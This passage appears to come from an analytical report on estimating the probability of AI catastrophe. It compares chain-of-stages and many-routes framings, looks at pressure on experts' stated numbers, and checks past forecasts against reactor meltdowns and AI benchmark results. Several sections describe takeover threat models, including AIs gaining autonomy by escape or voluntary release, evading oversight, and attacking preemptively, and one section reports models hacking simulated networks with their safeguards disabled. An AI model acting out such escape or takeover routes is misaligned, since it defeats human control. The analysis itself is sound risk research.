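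People can have good reasons to lower an estimate in deference to others. Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% before he saw the tournament's results, then lowered it to 20–25%, largely because it seemed hypocritical to ignore experts when he wanted others to trust them. He would have gone lower if McCluskey's account of the superforecasters' arguments had impressed him more. Someone who saw only the new number could not have told whether he had weighed the evidence or given in to pressure.

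### Whether the pressure has changed by late 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is direct testimony that high estimates can make people look less sensible, but it comes from one former employee talking about unnamed colleagues. It concerns what those colleagues say in public, so if he is right, the published numbers may be too low even if their beliefs are sound.

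Two senior colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then supported him under their own names. Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI systems, said that concern generally increases with seniority. This may be because senior staff know more, or because the company's earliest recruits were unusually worried to begin with. According to Maxwell, Hubinger also described the current risks as low, which would be surprising from someone who only wanted to cause alarm.

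*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk and calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, had signed a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. It must be easier to put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% in public when so many eminent people are visibly worried.

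High numbers also attract suspicion. Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. The charge fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left about two months before any of his equity would have vested. That removes one motive for him to exaggerate, but it isn't evidence about people who stayed.

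The news also favours frightening estimates over reassuring ones. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) observes that researchers' warnings about AI went largely unnoticed for years, and that the views that finally got the public's attention were some of the most extreme, because "fear sells". A researcher may be tempted to state a lower number than they believe, while the numbers that reach most readers are the highest ones. These two distortions could partly cancel out in the public's impression of expert opinion, but we can't assume that they do.

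In 2021 a sceptic was mostly supposed to doubt people who predicted disaster, but in 2026 a sceptic could just as well be supposed to doubt a company that says it can manage the danger. A rise in published estimates wouldn't show how much the pressure to give low ones has changed, because AI has also advanced so much in the same years.

An experiment could separate the wish to look sceptical from the fear of sounding alarmist. Researchers would ask some people for the chance of a catastrophe and others for the chance that humanity avoids one, and tell half of each group that their answers would appear under their names. If people want to look sceptical, the average answers to the two questions should add up to less than 100%, and the shortfall should be larger when answers are public. If they are afraid of sounding alarmist, making answers public should lower the estimates of catastrophe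 and raise the estimates of avoiding one, leaving the total about the same.

Carlsmith offered his remark as a reason for caution, without data, and the forecasters' high answers on other questions count against its broadest form. The narrower idea, that people give dramatic claims lower probabilities to seem sensible, is a plausible conjecture. The claim that some people soften their public statements has better support, though Coxon didn't say how much they soften them. These points give people a reason to ask themselves the question both ways round and to check whether they would state the same number anonymously, but they don't justify raising a particular sceptic's estimate.

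## Whether catastrophe needs many things to go wrong or survival needs many things to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argued that survival is a narrow target and that most possible futures end in ruin unless people steer carefully away from it. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at over 90%. He complained that people kept thinking he saw catastrophe as the narrow target, which humanity would hit only after getting past a series of obstacles, and couldn't see why he was so confident.

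Soares's claim is about AI and the world, not about how people answer questions. If he is right, a list of things that must all go wrong describes the risk badly, even for a reader unaffected by framing.

### Fifteen things that have to go right

Soares lists about fifteen conditions for survival, in three areas. First, the world has to be in a state where someone can use AI to make things safe, which requires a workable plan, a leading organisation that accepts it, enough time to carry it out before competitors catch up, and governments that don't get in the way. Second, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, which means seeing every lethal difficulty early enough to fix it, mostly without a real AGI to study. Third, the leading organisations have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and keep the technology from leaking.

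He expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he agreed that multiplying the chances of success would understate survival. The successes have a common cause, as they did for the strong and weak candidates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is highly competent about AI, in which case it has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten conditions. Otherwise, it has a 30% chance of meeting each one. The chance of meeting all ten is 6%, but multiplying the overall chance of meeting each condition, 36.5%, ten times gives 0.004%.

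Nearly all of the 6% comes from the possibility that humanity is competent, so the length of the list matters much less than it seems. Soares said his argument would fail if people were about to become far more competent about AI than about everything else. His main evidence that they won't is the US government's response to the coronavirus pandemic, including its restrictions on private testing. That is weak evidence for an estimate above 90%, and a critic could point to the vaccines that companies developed within a year as a counterexample.

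A commenter called titotal objected that Soares had left out a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If there is a 95% chance that people fail to meet the conditions, but only a 50% chance that the resulting AI wins, the risk is 47.5% rather than 95%. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that human intelligence is a low bar, because evolution never selected people for scientific ability. He pointed to Go, where humans last beat the best systems about a year after a machine first beat a human professional. His argument supports giving the premise a high probability but not leaving it out, since winning a board game doesn't require factories, allies or time to prepare unnoticed.

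Some of the listed conditions may also be close to certain. Needing many things to go right isn't fatal if each is likely enough, as Bensinger acknowledged in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. A rocket launch requires a great many parts to work at once, yet most of NASA's launches succeed. (NASA has of course had many launches to learn from, and Soares doubts that humanity will get a second attempt.)

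### What to expect when nobody knows

The same essay by MIRI quotes a listener's account of an interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel kept calling Yudkowsky's conclusion "wild". The listener thought Patel pictured extinction as the end of a long chain, so that breaking any link would save humanity, while Yudkowsky pictured continued human existence that way. On this account, each man thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

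Yudkowsky argues that uncertainty doesn't by itself create a chance of a good outcome. He says someone who doesn't understand rockets should expect their rocket to miss the Moon, not give it even odds because there are two possible outcomes. Aryeh Englander, who was questioning him, replied that people are also unsure whether the rocket comparison is the right one. He argued that other ways of thinking about AI imply much less risk, and that anyone who takes them seriously has to lower their estimate. For example, someone who gives 25% weight to views that imply a 5% risk can't put the overall risk above about 76%, even if the other views make doom certain.

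Yudkowsky replied that there are always hopeful people, even in hopeless situations, so their presence proves nothing. He is right about that, but his reply doesn't address optimists whose arguments have merit.

Both men have a point because they are uncertain about different things. If an AI system already has the power to rearrange the world and nobody knows its goals, survival looks unlikely, since few possible goals would leave room for people. But if the uncertainty is about whether any system will get that much power, catastrophe looks unlikely, because people are in charge now and most predicted upheavals never happen.

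### Several routes to the same disaster

In the usual story of AI catastrophe, researchers build an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes from its makers and takes over the world. Critics correctly object that this story contains many details, any of which could fail to happen. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) argues that catastrophe could happen without several of them.

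An AI could cause a catastrophe without having to escape, for instance. A company might put it in charge to make more money, or an owner might release it out of moral conviction, desperation or misplaced trust. It might also officially remain an adviser whose advice has been so good that no employee dares to go against it. An AI that isn't superintelligent could also cause a catastrophe if it is good enough at biological warfare, hacking or persuasion. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that such abilities could emerge anywhere between narrow systems and full superintelligence. An AI might also act before it is sure of winning. If several AIs each expect a rival to move first, one may attack despite poor odds, because waiting would make its odds worse.

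Sotala sets out these possibilities in a table with two levels of strategic advantage, nine sources of dangerous capability, nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy, and either one AI or several. Choosing one of each gives 324 combinations, though some make little sense. The number of combinations doesn't measure risk. Assigning each one a probability of only 0.1% would give a total of about 32%, and splitting one entry into two would raise that total even though nothing in the world had changed.

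The table is only partly disjunctive, because an AI still needs both capability and autonomy, though it can get each in several ways. If there is only a 10% chance that any AI becomes capable enough, the total probability can't exceed 10%, however many ways there are to gain autonomy. But considering more alternatives can raise the estimate for each requirement. Someone who gave autonomy a 20% chance because they had imagined only an escape might reasonably give it 80% after considering voluntary release, which would quadruple the total.

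Sotala's scenarios also include disasters well short of extinction, since a catastrophe here means at least ten million deaths. In one scenario, people contain several desperate AIs, but only after the AIs have done terrible damage. Sotala suggests that the resulting turmoil could make a later, worse failure more likely. Many of these routes therefore need a further step to reach an existential catastrophe.

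### When every survival story has to fail

Cappelen and colleagues list four routes to survival instead: a technical barrier, a ban, alignment, and oversight (detecting and disabling dangerous systems). Giving each route an even chance of failing puts the risk of catastrophe at 6.25%, and they also work through views that give the routes different chances.

| Chance that the story succeeds if earlier ones fail | Someone hopeful about alignment | Someone hopeful about a ban |
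|---|---|---|
| Technical barrier | 10% | 5% |
| Ban | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 40% | 10% |
| *Risk that all four fail* | 21.6% | 47.9% |

For a pessimist who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, the paper reports a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power, while five stories would give 24%.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that optimists need strong confidence in particular stories to keep the risk below 5%. For example, someone with an 80% chance of survival through a technical barrier or a ban would also need at least a 75% chance through alignment or oversight. But moderate confidence in each story is enough to reach those numbers. Two stories with a 55% chance each give about 80%, two with 50% give 75%, and all four with 53% bring the risk just under 5%. The form is supposed to make sceptics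 justify themselves, but a sceptic who gives each of the four stories about even odds comes out close to Carlsmith's original estimate.

The arithmetic favours the sceptic because catastrophe requires all four protections to fail. This account is conjunctive, so it is open to the usual mistake of adjusting later probabilities too little for earlier failures. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four stories "structurally independent", but they later say that the challenges facing alignment and oversight overlap. AI systems in conflict with humanity, for example, would be harder both to align and to control. If the person hopeful about alignment lowered their estimate for oversight from 40% to 20% for that reason, their estimate of the risk would rise from 21.6% to 28.8%.

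One protection can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of them evades the technology and destroys humanity.

In Cappelen and colleagues' oversight story, survival is also conjunctive. They define survival over a few thousand years, so oversight has to keep working throughout. A constant failure risk of one in a thousand per year gives about an 86% chance of failure over two thousand years. If the annual risk halved every century, that chance would be only about 18%. But they expect new capabilities to keep bringing back periods of danger, and their pessimism about oversight depends more on that expectation than on the number of years.

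In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung raises the opposite worry, that the method overstates the risk by overlooking ways to survive. He describes a world with many superhuman AI systems that don't share human goals. None can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single person has been able to conquer everyone else. People in that world survive without a technical barrier, alignment, or the ability to detect and disable dangerous systems themselves.

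Adding an entry for "any other way of surviving" would make the list logically complete, but Dung doesn't think it would solve the problem, because nobody can put a sensible probability on possibilities they haven't thought of. Broadening the definition of oversight to include his example wouldn't help either if the person who estimated oversight wasn't considering such a world. He recommends treating the result as an upper bound and pairing it with a lower bound from arguments for catastrophe.

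In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party, or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on it.

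The analogy is weaker than they suggest. People know from experience why friends miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilization live through the arrival of extremely powerful AI. Their doubt about the size of the error is reasonable, though. If the missing stories have a 20% chance of saving humanity when the other four fail, the estimate should fall by a fifth, from 21.6% to 17.3%. The missing stories would need a 50% chance to halve it.

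They accept a world of many AIs as a fifth story, but aren't sure how safe it would be. If 30% of the AIs were on humanity's side (an invented figure) and all of them bargained peacefully, people might keep about 30% of the world's resources. With a single AI, people would have a 30% chance of keeping everything and a 70% chance of losing everything. But the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and the hostile ones might find it easy to kill people even while other AIs tried to protect them.

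### One project and many projects

The proposal to treat the risk from each AI project as conjunctive, and the risk from all projects together as disjunctive, included rough estimates for the first AGI project. Its author thought this project would cause a catastrophe only if the system pursued goals in a way that gave it a reason to take over (35%), its makers failed to align it (25%), it got access to real-world resources (75%), and it was powerful enough to succeed (80%). Each figure assumes the earlier conditions are met, and the product is about 5%. Much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% give about 45%, so even then the first project would probably not cause a catastrophe.

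Humanity also has to survive every later project, and the author put the total risk at about 25%. On these numbers, four-fifths of the risk comes from projects after the first, so it is important to find alignment methods that keep working on stronger systems and to limit how many groups can build those systems.

The step from 5% to 25% depends on how the projects' risks are related. In every row of the table below, each project's individual risk is 5.25%.

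| How the risks are related | 1 project | 5 projects | 20 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 24% | 66% | 99.5% |
| 25% chance that AGI is dangerous; if so, each project has a 21% risk | 5% | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% chance that AGI is dangerous; if so, each project has a 52.5% risk | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All projects share one fate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With twenty projects, the total ranges from 5% to 66% even though each individual project is unchanged. When the risks have a common cause, the total levels off at the probability of that cause, and another eighty projects add almost nothing. For estimating the total, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the projects would fail for the same reason than to count them.

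The author's 25% could fit the second row, but the author expected projects to become safer with practice and with help from already aligned AI systems. If the risks were independent and each project were about 18% less dangerous than the one before, the total would again be about 25%, however many projects followed. If each were half as dangerous as the one before, the total would be only about 10%. Under the second row's assumptions, each safe project is good evidence that AGI isn't dangerous at all, whereas if the risks are independent, it is no evidence about the next project.

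### Whether the choice of form is an empty question

The same author thinks that arguing over whether AI risk is conjunctive is mostly a distraction, because anyone can write any event as an "and" or an "or". A long chain doesn't have to be improbable, since ten steps at 99% each have about a 90% chance of all happening. This is correct, and it rules out many bad arguments.

Restating a conjunctive claim in disjunctive form doesn't change how many failures a catastrophe requires. "Catastrophe requires all six failures" means that avoiding any one of them is enough to survive, not that any one of them causes a catastrophe. Two people who agree on the total risk can still disagree about whether one failure is enough, and that disagreement has practical consequences. For example, two worlds with six independent safeguards each can have the same chance of survival even if catastrophe requires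 all six to fail in one world and only one to fail in the other.

| | Survival requires all six safeguards | Survival requires any one safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each safeguard works | 89% | 11% |
| Chance of survival | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of survival if engineers perfect one safeguard | 56% | 100% |
| Chance of survival if one safeguard is lost | 0% | 44% |

If survival requires all six safeguards, it makes sense to spread effort widely and look for the weakest one, but if a single working safeguard is enough, it makes more sense to concentrate on whichever one people have the best chance of perfecting.

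One way to find out which world is more like ours is to take each supposedly fatal failure, assume everything else goes well, and ask whether catastrophe is still likely. A critic of disjunctive arguments for doom has asked for this kind of support, which Soares's list doesn't fully provide. If nobody solves alignment but governments and companies are cautious enough to wait, humanity might survive for as long as they keep waiting. If a company leaks its methods but alignment is easy, the leak may do little harm. Soares allows that very good technical solutions might make up for badly run teams or poor coordination. His conditions therefore partly substitute for one another, and survival is less conjunctive than a list of fifteen requirements suggests.

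The same test counts against some optimistic lists. Cappelen and colleagues list oversight as a separate way to survive, but it would probably do little good unless governments or companies were willing to switch off profitable systems. A way to survive that depends on several other things going right is a weak alternative to them.

### What makes one breakdown better than another

A stage belongs in a chain only if the catastrophe can't happen without it. Researchers who built an interactive model of Carlsmith's six premises held a workshop on it, where participants had trouble with the premise about a trillion dollars of damage. Some of them imagined an AI taking over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, with no obvious disaster along the way. In that scenario, the premise is either unnecessary or so close to the final outcome that it adds nothing. The model's builders suggested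 a shorter chain in which AGI arrives, people fail to align it, and it takes over.

A complete list is easy to write if the entries are broad enough. For example, "AI becomes extremely powerful" and "AI does not become extremely powerful" cover every case. But broad entries are hard to judge. Dung points out that a more general argument covers more of the ways things could go wrong, but its probabilities are harder to estimate. A sensible compromise is to start with broad alternatives that cover everything and divide one further only where there is evidence about its parts.

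The workshop also showed how one stage can hide many different situations. Suppose that alignment is hard and somebody has released a misaligned system. Well-behaved AI systems might be helping to defend people, earlier accidents might have led to strict controls, or the dangerous system might have arrived with no warning. A single probability of serious damage has to average over all of these. If the three situations are equally likely and the chances of damage are 10%, 20% and 90%, the answer should be 40%, and a reader who pictures only one situation will be off by at least 20 percentage points.

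Carlsmith's remedy, making a common cause explicit, also helps here. For example, the reader can first branch on whether humanity is competent, then estimate each later stage for both cases.

Engineers have a practical reason for preferring to list failures. According to *Fault Tree Analysis*, a guide by the software company PTC, people often find it easier to agree on what counts as a failure than on what counts as a success. That seems true of AI, since almost everyone would call extinction a failure, while few people agree on what a good future would look like. The guide adds that there are usually far fewer ways to fail than to succeed. This may hold for a well-understood machine, but Soares denies that it holds for AI.

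### Models that use both forms

The interactive model's builders wanted to avoid choosing between the two framings. They noticed that making every input in Carlsmith's chain more uncertain lowered the median estimate of catastrophe from 5% to about 0.75%. If survival instead required people to solve every problem on a list, the same change would raise the median. They called the effect an illusion because the average barely moves in either case, as with Bates's imaginary forecasters.

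The builders concluded that people should be uncertain about which form is right. A reader who expects civilization to muddle through in ways nobody can foresee will tend to think that survival has many routes. Someone who expects a fast and difficult transition, with many developers who could each cause a disaster, will tend to think that it has few. Suppose a reader gives 60% to the first view, which they think implies a 10% risk, and 40% to the second, which they think implies 80%. Their overall estimate is 38%. This calculation makes the two views explicit, but the result depends heavily on the 60%, which the reader still has to judge. At the time, the builders had only the chain based on Carlsmith's premises, so they had not yet made the planned comparison with a survival-based model.

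Sienicki and Sienicki combine the two forms differently in their October 2026 analysis. They reject any single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors, because a zero for any factor would make the whole risk zero, yet a terrorist can do great harm with an AI that has almost no autonomy and follows instructions perfectly. They therefore treat misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers as separate pathways, each with its own barriers. These pathways can interact, for example when competition leads a company to weaken its safeguards against misuse.

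They then divide existential outcomes into those that involve a civilization-wide disaster and those that don't:

P(existential outcome) = P(disaster) × P(permanent loss given disaster) + P(existential outcome without disaster)

The last term covers possibilities such as people gradually and permanently handing over control without any dramatic event. Sienicki and Sienicki don't assume independence or give probabilities. With invented numbers, a 20% chance of disaster, a 25% chance that the loss is permanent if disaster strikes, and a 3% chance of permanent loss without a disaster give a total 8% chance of permanent loss, or 5% without the last term.

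Their analysis also shows how judging a safety measure by a single stage can mislead. Suppose a safeguard prevents half of the disasters humanity would have recovered from, but only a fifth of the permanent ones. The chance of disaster falls from 20% to 11.5%, and the total risk falls from 8% to 7%. Yet the chance that a disaster is permanent rises from 25% to about 35%, because most of the disasters prevented were recoverable. Someone who looked only at that stage would think the safeguard had made things worse.

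## How stage-by-stage forecasts have fared against events

Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe in advance, or afterwards if the catastrophe kills everyone. But people have forecast other events by multiplying the probabilities of each stage, and some of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened. Nuclear engineering has the longest record for this comparison.

### Meltdowns in nuclear reactors

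By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. That record was too short to measure a small risk. Even if each reactor had a 1-in-200 chance of melting in any year, the chance of no meltdowns in that time would have been 37%. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), therefore estimated the risk by combining the failure rates of the parts.

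His team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree breaks down the failure of one system into failures of pumps, valves and people. The calculation was conjunctive along each path, because a burst pipe usually melts the core only if the emergency cooling also fails, and disjunctive across paths, because any one path is enough for a meltdown. The total came to about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1-in-200 chance each year of a meltdown among the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980.

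The result would be too low if the team had missed an important path. They admitted they couldn't prove their list was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed anything that would change the risk much. People who looked at Fischhoff and colleagues' fault trees for cars were also untroubled by what was missing.

The result would also be too low if safety systems tend to fail together. For example, a reactor might have three pumps, any one of which can cool the core, and each might have a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. But a flood, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each pump, could stop all three, which engineers call common-cause failure.

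Rasmussen's team knew that failures can share a cause. An appendix listed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers these "common mode failures" and ways to bound their probability. If each of three pumps has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing all three is at most 1 in 100, and at least 1 in a million if shared causes only raise it. These bounds differ by a factor of 10,000. Their geometric mean, 1 in 10,000, is a compromise between them rather than a measured failure rate.

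Engineers later began to estimate the shared part from records of actual failures. The simplest approach, the beta-factor method, assumes that a fixed share of each pump's failures stops all the pumps at once. If that share is 10%, the chance of all three failing is about 10% of 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,000. That chance is a thousand times higher than for independent pumps, and it depends almost entirely on the 10%.

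The study's summary did not convey how uncertain the numbers were. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its own history of the project, criticises the team for presenting very low probabilities so confidently with so little data. After an outside review in 1978, the commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and accepted the reviewers' criticism of the absolute risk figures. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

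The critics may have gone too far, however. The reviewers had said that the study "greatly understated" its margins of error. A 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, whose title begins with the study's report number, *WASH-1400*, compared the estimate with the experience of American, foreign and naval reactors, and defended it against the charge that it was too low. Nobody had yet looked inside the damaged core at Three Mile Island, and inspections later found that about half of it had melted.

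The record since then is longer but still ambiguous. American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and light-water reactors worldwide, the general type in the study, for perhaps 15,000. Besides the one at Three Mile Island, three melted at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. (Chernobyl's reactor was of a different type.)

| How one counts | Meltdowns | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 and meltdowns are independent |
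|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, counting accidents | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, counting reactors | 4 | 1 in 3,750 | under 1% |

The last row seems to refute the estimate only because it treats the three reactors at Fukushima as independent, when one tsunami knocked out the cooling for all of them. If they were independent, the chance of all three melting down in the same year, at 1 in 20,000 each, would be one in 8 trillion. The first two rows are better evidence, and they are compatible with both an accurate estimate and one that was several times too low. Operators also changed their plants after Three Mile Island, so the later record comes from slightly different reactors.

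According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the government polled experts directly in 1957 about an accident that could kill 3,400 people, and put its probability in the range of one in a million per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team multiplied probabilities to get about one in a billion for their own worst case, which would kill 3,300. That case also required bad weather and many people living nearby, which may account for much of the difference. No light-water reactor has had an accident of that size, so we can't tell which estimate was closer.

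### A 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043

The best-known long chain about AI is much more recent, and its deadline is still 16 years away. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be in large-scale use and able to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of any robot body and a share of training costs. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps it required.

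| Requirement by 2043 | Estimate in 2023 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AI | 60% | Probably too low |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | Too low for work that a computer can check, open for the rest |
| Running costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Too low for some computer work, open for the rest |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Open |
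| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Open |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Open, with some support for their concern |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Open |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Open |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | Open |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | Open |
| *All ten* | 0.4% | |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders remarked that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but believed they had avoided the usual errors. The product was lower than they had expected, but they trusted it over their intuition. Garfinkel also got a lower number than he expected when he used Carlsmith's premises, and he wondered if the list had biased him.

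In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders had doubts about whether the necessary algorithms would be invented in time, partly because AI still did badly at tasks such as walking, driving and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. Their main cautionary example was driving. They listed 31 predictions of when cars would drive themselves, and judged 27 too optimistic and four too early to call. They weren't sure that AI drivers would match human ones on cost and quality even by 2043. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but this doesn't show that they match human drivers on cost.

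The second requirement concerns skills that people learn slowly through trial and error. AI systems have since made rapid gains in coding and mathematics by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new direction for research. Much of the work Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind is like this.

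Running costs lowered the total probability more than any other stage, and this is also the stage where the most has changed since the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. To run for less than $25 an hour, AI would therefore have to use about a thousandth of the computation they estimated for a brain. They put the chance of the necessary software and hardware progress at 16%.

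Costs are already below that for at least one demanding task. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in 5 hours and 18 minutes in the quickest of 12 runs, using computing that cost an estimated $50. That is a little over $9 an hour, and a person would probably have taken longer. The figure excludes the cost of training, and the quickest run makes the model look better than a typical run would. The result also isn't evidence about physical work.

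If the first three requirements are treated as certain, multiplying the other seven probabilities gives 10.4%, about 26 times the original total. That assumption is too strong, because "nearly all valuable work" includes many jobs that AI can't yet do. But raising those three probabilities only to 90%, 70% and 50% still gives 3.3%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had called even 3% unlikely.

Each of the last five requirements is that something not happen, so a few years without such an event are little evidence that the requirement will be met. If the yearly risk is constant, a 70% chance of avoiding a disruptive war over 20 years should rise only to about 74% after three years without one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected AI progress to make some of these requirements harder to meet, because frightened governments would be more likely to regulate AI and rival powers would be more likely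 to fight over it. The calls for a slowdown in late 2026, including some from the heads of AI companies, fit the expectation about regulation.

Even if their 0.4% estimate proves right, it won't be an upper bound on the risk of catastrophe. They say themselves that cost and versatility don't matter for an attack that an AI needs to carry out only once. A system that is too expensive to replace a cleaner could still design a virus.

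### Which forecasts get remembered

Silver's forecast, the reactor study and the 0.4% figure are a very small, non-random sample. Silver's forecast is famous because Trump won. A hundred well-calibrated forecasts of 2% should produce about two such upsets, and people will write about those two and overlook the other 98, which could be equally good examples of multiplying stage probabilities.

Underestimates of small probabilities also come to light much sooner than overestimates. One or two early meltdowns would cast doubt on a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Showing that the rate was too high would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, because only then would the chance of seeing none, if the rate were correct, fall to 5%. A record of forecasts made by multiplying probabilities will therefore seem to support Yudkowsky's criticism even if the forecasts are too high as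 often as they are too low.

Of the three multiplied forecasts, the reactor estimate comes closest to having been confirmed by events, at least for American plants. None of the three has clearly proved too high. The 27 predictions about self-driving cars did prove too optimistic, but most were dates that executives and officials announced, not results of multiplying stage probabilities, so forecasts made without multiplication can also be wrong.

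### What forecasters expected from AI in 2022

Direct forecasts about AI have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Four of these concerned how well AI would do on standard tests: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension on long texts (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

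| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, and the superforecasters' were lower. On average, the experts gave what happened two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and almost four times as much for the Olympiad. The four errors are related, because a single period of fast progress could produce all four results. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures, which gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, therefore greatly exaggerates how wrong they were.

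The forecasters were not generally pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Across all the questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of the existing trend.

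Participants gave these probabilities directly, so their errors are evidence that they underestimated AI progress, not that multiplying probabilities is flawed. The errors are also weak evidence about catastrophe, since someone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability may still be right about whether it will kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the settled questions and how much existential risk they expected.

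Such verdicts can change quickly, as a more recent direct forecast shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. She extrapolated the existing trend and raised the result slightly. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative.

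In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's original forecast of 24. But METR had switched to a new and harder set of tasks, so we can't say that her forecast was right after all.

### When a stage comes true

The same results bear on Carlsmith's argument. If his first two premises are true, meaning that people can build APS systems affordably by 2070 and have strong incentives to do so, his other 2021 numbers give

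0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

Treating these two premises as fulfilled nearly doubles his original estimate of 5.1%. The increase is smaller for forecasters who already thought the premises likely. The superforecasters who reviewed his argument had given them 80% and 90%, so granting both raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

The first premise requires AI that makes plans, understands what it could gain from power, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power. Hacking is one of Carlsmith's examples. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted any way in, so the models had to find one. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack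 on a small, weakly defended network until April.

The test had important limits. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A network with defenders could be much harder to break into. But the first premise is about what a system can do, and turning off safeguards is a reasonable way to measure that.

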